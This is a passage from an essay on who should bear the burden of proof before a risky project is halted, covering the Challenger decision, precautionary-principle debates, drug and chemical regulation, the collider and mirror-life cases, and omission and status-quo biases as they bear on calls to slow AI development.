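On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning. Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, which were built in segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to keep hot gas in. Cold rubber stiffens and seals slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier launch, the rings had been at about 53°F (12°C), and gas had got past the first ring in two joints. The forecast was below freezing, so the engineers recommended waiting until the rings would be at least 53°F. By about 11 that night, Thiokol's managers had withdrawn the recommendation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

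Before a shuttle flight, a contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster contractor Thiokol, told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, that before this launch the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, had presented the advice against launching and then voted to launch. He testified that the conversation with NASA had led Thiokol to look for proof that the motor would fail, and that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, told Boisjoly that such proof was impossible. Five joints had held, so a claim that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

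The evidence that night was thin. The 53°F launch had left the most soot between the rings, but gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Nobody had tested a joint at the forecast temperature, and when asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. This was enough to stop the launch under the usual rule, which required proof that the rings would seal in such cold, but not under the reversed rule, which required proof that they wouldn't. Lund came to both conclusions within a few hours. Thiokol's managers also gave weight to tests in which damaged rings had still sealed, but they had learned nothing new about the cold.

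Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley's *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989) later estimated from the earlier flights that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13 per cent chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure, against about 2 per cent at 60°F. These figures would have fallen far short of proving that the rocket would fail, but waiting for warmer weather would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. NASA spent roughly $1.7 billion on a replacement shuttle, so the wait was worth about $187 million, not counting the crew's lives. Thiokol's contract set the penalty for a delay caused by its boosters at $10 million (Michigan Public, *40 years after Challenger*, 2026).

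After years in the archives, the sociologist Diane Vaughan came to doubt that the launch decision was simply a matter of reckless managers and brave engineers. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) reports that the same Thiokol engineers had repeatedly recommended flying with damaged O-rings, and that all but two of those on the call thought the analysis against launching was flawed. She later counted 15 working engineers on the call, of whom the commission heard only the seven who opposed the launch (*Theorizing disaster*, 2004). NASA had always required numbers in its launch reviews and given no weight to intuition. The managers therefore kept the ordinary standard of proof but wrongly applied it to the case against launching. Vaughan calls the decision a mistake rather than misconduct, and the reversed burden helps explain how conscientious people could make it.

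Whether the burden of proof shifted is still disputed. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, quote the Thiokol manager Brian Russell as saying that the call felt very much like an ordinary readiness review. They reply that the rockets were colder than the 40°F limit of their certified range, so NASA could have considered them ready only by assuming they would work until someone proved they would fail. Forty years after the call, Russell told Michigan Public that the engineers had been in "an absolute lose situation".

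Past approvals probably helped shift the burden of proof onto objectors. Each time a shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and treated the safe return as evidence for the next flight. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. NASA had certified *Challenger* as ready two weeks before the call, so anyone who objected on the evening before launch was trying to overturn a decision.

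A burden of proof is especially dangerous when the side that bears it needs the other side's permission to gather evidence. In 2003, after foam hit the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch, engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers turned down a request to the Defense Department and told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that the engineers had to prove the foam was a threat, and only the pictures could help them do it. *Columbia* broke up on its way home.

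### Precaution and its critics

Environmental lawmakers have argued about the same choice since the 1970s, when West Germany restricted air pollutants it suspected of killing forests, without waiting for conclusive evidence. The German term for this approach, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, became the *precautionary principle* in English.

The weak form of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under this form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out a halt threshold of 100 per cent but little else. A government that waits until harm is 60 per cent likely before acting could still claim to follow the principle.

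In 1998, environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin, agreed on a strong form of the precautionary principle. Their statement says that if an activity threatens health or the environment, its proponent should bear the burden of proof, and precautions should begin before science has fully established cause and effect. It does not specify a standard of proof, meaning how strong the proponent's evidence of safety must be.

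The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that when forecasts conflict and the stakes are high enough, the worse forecast should take priority over the better one. He thought modern technology develops too fast for people to correct their errors, and that humanity can do without the greatest good if it avoids the evils it couldn't survive. He also thought nobody has the right to bet the existence of humanity. In his view, a leader may risk everything to prevent a supreme evil, but not to make life better. For decisions of this kind, Jonas would treat a doubtful but possible catastrophe as if it were certain, so he would accept practically no risk of a technology ending humanity, whatever its benefits.

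The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's main objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that must avoid any unproven risk can't allow nuclear power, because reactors may melt down. It also can't replace nuclear power with coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, or leave people without electricity. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, they fear a new drug's side effects more than the disease it would treat.

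Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that Sunstein's objection defeats only a careless version of the principle. A usable version has to specify how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it, before a precaution is due. Anyone who proposes a precaution must then apply the same test to it. If a ban on nuclear power would cause harms just as serious and just as well supported as those it would prevent, that version gives no guidance on the ban, and its users need stricter conditions for taking precautions. Steel's reply makes the principle coherent, but its users now have to compare the harms of acting with the harms of not acting, which is much of what Sunstein wanted. Sunstein also accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, so the two disagree less about extreme cases than they first appear to.

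Max More, a philosopher and advocate of using technology to enhance human beings, proposed the opposite rule in 2004. His *proactionary principle* treats the freedom to innovate as valuable in itself and puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Under the principle, they should rely on science rather than public alarm, and count the benefits a restriction would prevent as well as the harm. But More also wants measures to be proportionate to the size and probability of the danger. For the project with a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, a 15 per cent risk means an expected loss of 5. Critics who could establish that figure would have a good case under More's own principle for a restriction with few drawbacks, even though disaster is unlikely. He disagrees with supporters of precaution mainly about what to do when nobody can establish the figure.

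Adam Thierer's preferred default is *permissionless innovation*. People may try new technologies and business models unless somebody makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and society deals with most problems as they appear. He argues that planning for every worst case prevents the best outcomes. His favourite example is the commercial internet, which is a good example only for harms that people can notice and repair. Thierer himself makes an exception for dangers that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. That exception would have done little to help the *Challenger* engineers, who warned of a catastrophe but had no compelling case that it would happen.

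### Drugs, chemicals and asbestos

American drug law once put the burden of proof on the government. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without testing the mixture on animals, and more than 100 people died. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so officials could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but an application still took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time.

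In September 1960 the FDA assigned a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey, to the application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in many countries. She had no proof that it was dangerous, but she found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. By the time doctors abroad linked the drug to severe limb defects, it had harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA knew of 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors. Kelsey was in much the same position as the *Challenger* engineers, with grounds for suspicion and no proof, except that the law put the burden of proof on the company.

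In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and ended automatic approval. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half. He blamed the new law, though other researchers have pointed to causes that would have reduced the number anyway. Patients who go without a useful drug are much harder to identify than those a bad drug injures. Even when companies bear the burden of proof, the right standard of evidence depends on the disease, as Montazerhodjat and Lo showed by calculating error rates.

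For industrial chemicals, Congress put most of the burden of proof on the regulator. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without requiring tests. Companies had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, but they didn't have to test it, and they could begin if the agency took no action. Before the EPA could order tests, it usually had to show that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, which was hard to do without tests. In about three decades, the EPA required testing for fewer than 200 of the existing chemicals and restricted five.

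In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a phased ban on almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers challenged it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. The court accepted that asbestos causes cancer, but the law required the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The EPA had compared a total ban with doing nothing, without working through the options in between. The court also found that the agency had paid too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes that might work less well.

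Some of the court's criticism was fair. By the EPA's own estimates, the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would have cost $200–300 million and saved about seven lives over 13 years, fewer than the judges expected toothpicks to kill. A regulator should consider whether the same money would save more lives elsewhere. But the court also required the EPA to assess every milder measure before banning a known carcinogen, and this burden was so heavy that the agency didn't try to ban another existing chemical under this part of the law for a quarter of a century.

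Congress rewrote the law in 2016. It removed the "least burdensome" test, allowed the EPA to order tests without first showing a risk, and barred companies from selling a new chemical until the agency had made a finding about its safety. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported, but gave some users up to 12 years to stop. In 2025 the agency told a court that it would reconsider the ban, then dropped that plan within weeks. For chemicals already on sale, the government still bears the burden of showing an unreasonable risk.

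The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 under the slogan "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, with more tests for larger amounts. More than 20,000 substances are now registered. But registering a substance doesn't mean it has been approved, and inspectors have often found missing or poor data in the files of substances that stayed on sale. REACH puts the burden of proof on companies, but in practice they have to prove little at the registration stage.

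EU chemicals law is stricter about the most hazardous substances, which it places on an authorisation list. After a set date, companies need permission to use them. In 2016 the European Commission permitted certain uses of two lead-based pigments although it was unsure whether safer pigments could replace them. Sweden sued and won, first in 2019 and again on appeal in 2021. The courts held that the applicant has to prove that no suitable alternative exists, and that the Commission can't grant permission while it still has real doubts. In the asbestos case, by contrast, the unexamined alternatives counted against the regulator.

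| Rule | Who must produce the evidence | Result if it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs before 1938 | Government | Drug stays on sale |
| US drugs since 1962 | Company | No sale |
| US existing chemicals | Government | Chemical stays on sale |
| US new chemicals, 1976–2016 | Government, within 90 days | Sale goes ahead |
| US new chemicals since 2016 | Mostly company | No sale, or sale under restrictions |
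| REACH registration | Company | Sale usually continues while it fills gaps |
| REACH authorisation | Company | No use after the set date |
| REACH restriction | Public authorities | Substance stays on sale |

### A tiny chance of losing everything

Chemicals do their damage gradually, and a regulator can count cases. Courts had a much harder problem in 2008, when opponents of the Large Hadron Collider sued to stop it from starting. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, had built the machine to smash protons together at record energies. The plaintiffs feared it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

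Physicists had a strong argument that the collider was safe, because cosmic rays hit the Earth with even higher energies. CERN estimates that these collisions already equal about a million collider programmes. The argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly off into space, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. In 2008, Giddings and Mangano closed most of this gap by showing that dense stars would trap even the fast black holes. If such black holes were dangerous, they would long ago have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

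The American courts never weighed this evidence. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii, and the judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid for too small a part of the project for American environmental law to apply. In 2010 the appeals court ruled that Wagner had no right to sue, since a speculative fear of future harm isn't an injury. Germany's constitutional court rejected a similar complaint that year. It reasoned that a complainant must give a coherent account of how a disaster would happen, however large the disaster, since otherwise anybody could block any research by imagining one.

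The German court's concern is reasonable, but a rule that ignores every speculative harm treats a one-in-a-million chance of the end of the world as if it were zero. With eight billion people, even a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight expected deaths, and no court would dismiss eight certain deaths as trivial. Counting expected deaths doesn't give judges a workable standard either, because any fear they can't rule out completely would then be enough to stop an experiment. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson points out that judges can't check the physics, and that nearly all the experts who could help them belong to the field whose experiment is being challenged. He suggests that judges examine what they can understand, such as how often the safety argument has changed and whether the people who made it had something to gain.

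Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a very low estimate of risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster if it does is one in 1,000. The total risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. A second, independent safety argument would therefore lower the estimated risk more than making the first one more precise. The collider had several such arguments, which is a better reason for letting it run than any the courts gave.

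### Mirror life

Biologists faced a danger of similar size in 2024 and placed the burden of proof on themselves. The molecules of living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make some of the mirror-image molecules, and a few laboratories hoped to build a whole mirror bacterium from them.

*Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published by 38 scientists in December 2024, warned against creating bacteria from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had worked towards creating such bacteria herself. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules and might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators couldn't digest it. It could feed on simple nutrients whose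 molecules are identical to their mirror images, or live on light and carbon dioxide if it could photosynthesise. It might therefore spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody do so unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

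The scientists warning about mirror bacteria haven't proved that one would survive outdoors, and they don't claim to have. It might grow too slowly to compete, or immune systems might cope better than the scientists fear. Under the rule courts applied to colliders, the danger would be too speculative to stop anything. The scientists' stricter rule is easier to defend here because there is no natural evidence of safety comparable to cosmic rays for colliders, and a self-copying organism couldn't be recalled. The gain is also small. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting medicines, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. If the possible loss is a million times the gain, a launch is justified only if the chance of that loss is below about one in a million.

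No safety test could easily show a risk that low. Researchers can study how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, but those studies might reveal a danger more easily than rule one out, and the most direct test would require creating the organism. The burden may therefore be impossible to meet, which makes the recommendation close to a permanent ban. Banning the whole organism would sacrifice few benefits, but extending the ban to the steps towards it would sacrifice more. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists broadly agreed not to create mirror life but disagreed about where to stop, particularly over mirror versions of ribosomes, which cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome would be useful for making drugs but would also remove a main obstacle to a mirror cell. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists named mirror life among the threats behind its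 Doomsday Clock setting and complained that the world still had no plan to deal with it.

### Restraint without proof of harm

Nobody was about to make money from mirror life, but people have also held back valuable technologies. Katja Grace argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that restraint is much more common than people assume. Her examples, all held back at least partly for safety or ethical reasons, include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering, new recreational drugs and a good deal of medical research.

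Nuclear power, which has had serious accidents, fits the view that restraining a technology requires proof of harm. But opponents of some other technologies haven't had to show harm. Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over Sweden in 2021 to test equipment for an experiment on cooling the planet. The flight would have released nothing, and the later experiment less than two kilograms of mineral dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and environmental groups objected to the idea of engineering the climate. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Many European countries have agreed to ban human cloning as contrary to human dignity, an objection that better safety data couldn't answer.

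Grace's most troubling example is the vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that causes sore throats and sometimes rheumatic fever, which can damage the heart. In the 1960s doctors gave an experimental vaccine to 21 children whose siblings had had rheumatic fever, and three of the vaccinated children developed it. The FDA prohibited such vaccines in 1979 and lifted the prohibition only in the mid-2000s, while the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Three cases among 21 children were a good reason to stop that trial, but not to obstruct every other version of the vaccine for a quarter of a century.

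Grace's list doesn't show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out technologies that people tried and failed to hold back. Some of its entries may also have stalled because they were expensive or unpopular. But one real case is enough to refute the claim that restraint always needs proof of harm, and she has several. The strength of the evidence doesn't explain well which technologies were stopped. One vaccine needed permission before anyone could use it, and three sick children helped to keep it out of trials for decades. Asbestos was already on sale and stayed on sale, even though everyone in court agreed that it was deadly.

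## Harm by acting and harm by not acting: is the higher bar for stopping a bias?

Grace began a 2022 piece on slowing down AI with a conversation that had gone on around her for years. Some people said that AI might kill everyone, so they should design a godlike AI of perfect goodness to prevent it. When others called this extremely ambitious, the first group replied that it was very important and that they were very smart. After a decade and a half, they gave up because it was too hard. The others then suggested trying to stop people from building the dangerous AI. The first group thought this was delusional because it would mean coordinating lots of people.

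Grace thought it was a mistake to apply "such different standards of ambition" to the two plans. She suspected this was partly because impeding someone else's project feels uncomfortably adversarial, and so seems to need more justification than working on one's own. She was describing her own corner of the AI safety community, and was only tentatively in favour of slowing AI. The idea has since reached Congress, but her concern about unequal standards applies to anyone who finds stopping a dangerous technology more outlandish than building it.

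### One standard of ambition

People who work on alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, have made enormous efforts despite enormous obstacles. Grace says that if they had given up on alignment as readily as on slowing AI, the field wouldn't exist. She also doubts that slowing AI is much harder than building a safe version of a machine that could take over the world, and doing so before anyone else builds a dangerous one.

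An expected-value calculation supports her up to a point. Suppose a project has a 20 per cent chance of losing 990 and otherwise gains 10, so its expected value is −190. Technical work that removed all the danger would raise that value to 10, an improvement of 200, while stopping the project would raise it to zero, an improvement of 190. If each effort costs 5 and has a 5 per cent chance of working, the technical work has a net expected value of 5 and the attempt to stop the project has one of 4.5. When both have the same small chance of success, that chance is no reason to pursue one and dismiss the other.

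But the chances may not be equal. A few researchers can work on alignment without anyone's permission, while slowing AI takes the cooperation of people who profit from it. Grace replies that coordination doesn't always need a treaty. People everywhere avoid eating sand because hardly anyone wants to eat it, she argues, and people who believed that AI would probably kill them wouldn't want to build it either. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would slow progress noticeably, but admits she has little evidence. Amodei's example counts against that guess, since he takes the danger seriously and keeps building AI. It doesn't refute the guess, though, because he also favours a slower pace for the whole industry.

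Grace suspects that people also underrate partial success, treating a temporary delay as no delay at all. Even one extra year gives eight billion people more time to do safety research, change their minds or reach an agreement.

Side effects are a better reason to hold a plan to slow AI to a higher standard than alignment research. Alignment research that fails usually leaves the world much as it was, but a failed campaign to slow AI could do damage. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, feared that pushing for regulation would fail and make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies. The blogger Scott Alexander worried that it would mostly slow the most careful companies. Grace answers Byrnes that many AI researchers share the fear of extinction, and that people outside the safety community could do the campaigning. She also argues that regulators needn't understand AI to slow it, since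 obstructing something is easier than making it work. That doesn't answer Alexander, because a clumsy rule could slow AI overall and still leave the least careful company in front. Anyone who cites side effects to set a higher standard should be able to say how large and how likely the damage would be.

### The experiments

*Omission bias* means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. Much of the early evidence comes from studies of hypothetical vaccines. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent all those deaths, but its side effects would kill some children, not necessarily those who would have died of the disease. They asked the students how many deaths from side effects the government should tolerate in a compulsory vaccination programme.

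With any number of deaths below 10, the vaccine would save lives overall. Yet 23 per cent of the students would tolerate no deaths, 57 per cent set a limit between 1 and 8, and only 9 per cent accepted 9 or more. When the students learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47 per cent accepted the maximum of 9. Many had evidently objected to causing a death that wouldn't otherwise have happened, even if the vaccine prevented several others.

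In a second, smaller experiment, students set one limit on vaccine deaths for vaccinating their own child and another for supporting a law that required vaccination for everyone. The averages were 5.5 and 5.8 deaths, too close to count as different. The students were no stricter when the decision would be imposed on others, which is some evidence against the idea that interference feels wrong in itself. The average of 5.5 also gives a rough measure of the bias, since it implies that students considered a death from the vaccine about 1.8 times as bad as a death from the disease.

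In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked 57 students to judge John, a tennis player who knows that the salad dressing at dinner will make his opponent ill. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another he keeps quiet while his opponent orders it. John wants the same result in both, but 65 per cent of the students rated keeping quiet as less immoral than recommending the dressing. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or withholds the truth, 68 per cent made the same distinction.

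The bias was much weaker when people made the decision themselves, and they usually chose the lower risk. Spranca and colleagues described an infection with a 20 per cent chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that prevented this but had a 15 per cent chance of causing brain damage itself. The 48 participants rated doing nothing above the safer treatment in 13 per cent of comparisons. When the two risks were swapped, they rated the more dangerous treatment above doing nothing in 2 per cent.

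Later work confirms the effect on moral judgement. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness experiment with 313 Americans, after publicly registering their plan. Each participant saw only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare acting with not acting. Participants still rated harmful acts as more immoral than harmful omissions, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen rating of the act would be harsher than one of the omission about 63 per cent of the time.

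*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a preregistered analysis of 13 articles, reports an average effect of 0.45, with an uncertainty range of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect is stronger for morality and blame than for decisions. Some signs suggest that studies that found no effect went unpublished.

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute whether the vaccine studies reveal a general bias. Jamison and colleagues summarise the criticism as saying that questions about children's deaths may trigger fixed beliefs, and that asking people to balance small probabilities is more confusing than asking whether they would vaccinate. The replication avoids both problems, but it tested how people judge someone else's misconduct, which is quite different from deciding whether to ban a technology.

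Even if the effect is real, calling it a bias requires an argument that it is an error. Ritov and Baron imagine a choice between killing five people and letting ten die, all drawn at random from the same population. Everybody in that population is twice as likely to die if the decision-maker does nothing, so everybody would want her to act. The argument fits AI fairly well, because the same people face both the danger of AI and the loss of its benefits, although the old and the young don't face them equally.

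The bias may still serve the person who has it. According to *The omission strategy*, the way others morally judge acts can explain why people choose omissions. An official who leaves a dangerous project alone may therefore be sensibly protecting herself from blame, at the expense of the people the project endangers.

### What counts as doing nothing

Omission bias can't by itself explain why people would launch on modest evidence but demand strong evidence before they halt, because launching is also an act, and the bias raises the bar for both. For the project with a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, ignoring the cost of enforcement, an unbiased person's launch and halt thresholds are both a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Suppose somebody instead counts harm she causes by acting as 1.8 times as bad as harm she allows. Her launch threshold falls to 10/(10 + 162), or about 6 per cent, because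 she would cause the disaster by launching. Her halt threshold rises to 18/(18 + 90), or about 17 per cent, because she would cause the loss of the project's benefits by halting it.

The bias opens a gap by making her more cautious about launching, which is the opposite of what developers are accused of. Once the project starts, carrying on feels like doing nothing, so her threshold for stopping it also rises to 17 per cent. At a 12 per cent risk, she would refuse to start the project but would continue it if it were already under way. Someone who thought like the students who tolerated no vaccine deaths would never start a risky project or stop one already under way. In the *Challenger* case, an earlier approval had made launching the default by the time the engineers objected.

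A bias of this size also can't explain a very large gap. With a possible loss of 990 and a gain of 10, an unbiased person's threshold for halting is 1 per cent. Omission bias alone would raise that threshold to 50 per cent only if a person counted harm from a ban as 99 times as bad as the same harm from leaving the project alone.

People also favour things as they are. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave students choices such as how to invest an inheritance. An option was more popular among students who read that the money was already invested in it than among those who saw a neutral list. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculated from the results that two candidates who would split the vote evenly as newcomers would finish 59 to 41 if one were the incumbent. Xiao and colleagues reran four of the scenarios in 2021 with 311 people and found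 the bias in three, but not in a choice of car colour.

Keeping things as they are usually means doing nothing, so these experiments can't separate a preference for the current arrangement from a preference for inaction. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated them by including choices in which the current arrangement would change unless the person objected. Fifty students chose between student loans, insurance policies and other everyday options. Among the choices that depended on which option required action, 72 per cent favoured inaction. Among those that depended on which option was current, 51 per cent favoured the current one, about what chance would produce.

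AI development will change the world unless somebody intervenes, so someone who really wanted to preserve the status quo would favour a pause, while someone who preferred not to act would favour letting companies carry on.

People also count unknowns more heavily against acting than against not acting. In the vaccine experiments, some students read that only certain children were susceptible to the side effects and that no test could identify them. The overall risk was the same, but the average number of vaccine deaths the students would accept fell from 5.5 to 4.4. A similar unknown about the disease made no significant difference. People will therefore give heavy weight to the unknown dangers of a new AI model if they see releasing it as the act, and to the unknown side effects of a pause if they see pausing as the act.

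The decision-maker's job can reverse the bias toward inaction. Ritov and Baron note that people favour action when they see the decision-maker as responsible for those affected. A safety regulator might therefore intervene at a lower level of risk than a legislator with the same evidence and values.

### Would faster be better?

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper on human enhancement, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect bias toward the status quo. If someone thinks raising human intelligence would be bad, we can ask her whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks both would be bad, she should explain why the present level happens to be the best one. If she can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

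Someone who opposes slower AI progress should likewise say whether faster progress would be better. They can consistently answer that it would, because it would bring cures sooner, but this commits them to supporting measures that speed AI up. Grace lists some safety reasons for the same answer. Besides the fear of a sudden jump after a delay, she mentions that if money for hardware grows at a fixed rate, pushing ahead today may leave less room to speed up near the dangerous stage. She thinks these arguments could go either way.

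If she thinks faster would be worse too, she has to defend the present speed. Bostrom and Ord accept that such a defence is sometimes possible. For example, evolution may have balanced some human traits so that a change in either direction does harm. No similar process has set the speed of AI development, which results from chip prices, investment and competition between companies. She could argue more plausibly that any change of speed would be disruptive. That is a good reason to tolerate a slightly wrong speed, but a poor one if she thinks the risk of extinction is substantial. Or she could say that she doesn't know which direction is better, but then she shouldn't be confident that slowing down would be harmful.

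Supporters of slower progress face the same test. Someone who wants a six-month pause should be able to explain why a five-year pause wouldn't be better. She might answer that six months is long enough to run a particular set of tests, or that a longer pause would let too much computing power build up.

The present speed is also somewhat unclear. If investment keeps growing, progress may accelerate without any new decision, and holding it at today's rate would itself require a restriction.

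Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test, the *double reversal test*, allows for the trouble of making a change. Suppose someone opposes slowing AI today, but would want rules to bring progress back to today's speed if a discovery doubled it. The discovery happens and the rules are adopted. A few years later the discovery stops helping, and with the rules still in force, progress falls to half of today's speed. If she would keep the rules, she apparently prefers the slower speed, and her objection to slowing AI looks like status quo bias. If she would go to the trouble of lifting them, she passes the test.

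### Why people start too readily

If omission bias makes people slow to launch, eagerness to launch must have another cause, and overconfidence is an obvious candidate. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 business owners for *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988). Of these, 81 per cent put their own chance of success at 70 per cent or more, and a third said they were certain to succeed. On average, the owners gave businesses like their own about a 60 per cent chance.

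Overconfidence changes a developer's estimate of the risk but not her threshold for launching. If she has the 6 per cent threshold calculated above for omission bias and underestimates her project's danger by two thirds, she will launch at a true risk of up to about 17 per cent. Outsiders with the same omission bias won't intervene below 17 per cent, so the project goes ahead at risks well above the 10 per cent that an unbiased person would accept. Overconfidence doesn't explain why outsiders are reluctant to intervene, though. If the developer thinks her rivals are more dangerous than she is, as the business owners' answers suggest she might, she should be more willing to stop them.

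People who start companies are also self-selected. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had players decide whether to enter a market in which the top-ranked entrants made money and the rest lost it. More players entered when rank depended on skill than when it depended on luck, especially among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. As a group, those entrants usually lost money. They seemed to forget that their competitors had also volunteered because they thought themselves skilled.

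Grace points out that many people who worried about AI's safety went on to develop it, some as heads of companies. The founders of AI companies may be unusually confident that they can build it safely, even if they aren't optimistic about AI in general, and people without that confidence may have stayed out. This selection would make the unilateralist's curse worse than random errors alone would. But the evidence for it is indirect, because misjudging a business's prospects is different from misjudging the chance of a catastrophe. Campaigners against AI are self-selected too, for believing that it is dangerous.

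People treat money already spent on a project as a reason to continue, even when it shouldn't be. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company whose new plane was 90 per cent finished when a competitor began selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 would have spent the last million dollars to finish it. Arkes and Blumer asked another 60 people about spending a million dollars on the same inferior plane, without mentioning any earlier investment, and only 10 would have spent it.

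Some of the pressure to continue is legitimate. Suppose a model costs 6 to build, would bring in 10 if all went well and would cause a loss of 90 if it didn't. Before spending the money, the developer should go ahead only if the risk is below 4 per cent. Once she has built the model, she can't recover the 6, and launching is worthwhile up to a risk of 10 per cent. At a 7 per cent risk, she could therefore reasonably refuse to build the model but launch it if it were already finished. Only a threshold above 10 per cent would be a sign of sunk-cost bias. Bostrom's proposed pause before deployment would therefore come when developers have the most reason to continue and the bias is probably strongest.

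## Justifying interference with someone else's project

Even an unbiased person might want better evidence before stopping someone else's project than before starting her own, because stopping people usually means forcing them. The moral argument for this is that coercion needs a justification, while people are free to build things without owing anyone an explanation, so whoever wants to stop a builder must show that the project harms others.

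John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that the burden of proof lies with those who oppose liberty. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), advised legislators to leave people free when other considerations are evenly balanced. Gerald Gaus later held that people have no standing duty to justify what they do, but that anyone who interferes with them must justify doing so.

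These premises determine who bears the burden of proof but not how much proof is needed, so they don't imply that the builder's critics must show that disaster is likely. Mill thought a "definite risk of damage" to other people was enough to remove an action from the protection of liberty. Feinberg added that the graver a harm is, the less likely it has to be before the state may forbid the conduct, and that the state should tolerate more risk from useful conduct. This is close to the reasoning behind B/(B + L). The presumption of liberty can therefore justify a halt threshold somewhat above the launch threshold, but Mill and Feinberg don't support requiring a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe before intervening.

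Opponents of an AI pause sometimes argue that because governments don't pause most new technologies, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to pause AI. But governments do make companies prove that medicines and airliners are safe, so the argument depends on which technologies AI resembles.

### Is imposing a risk an interference too?

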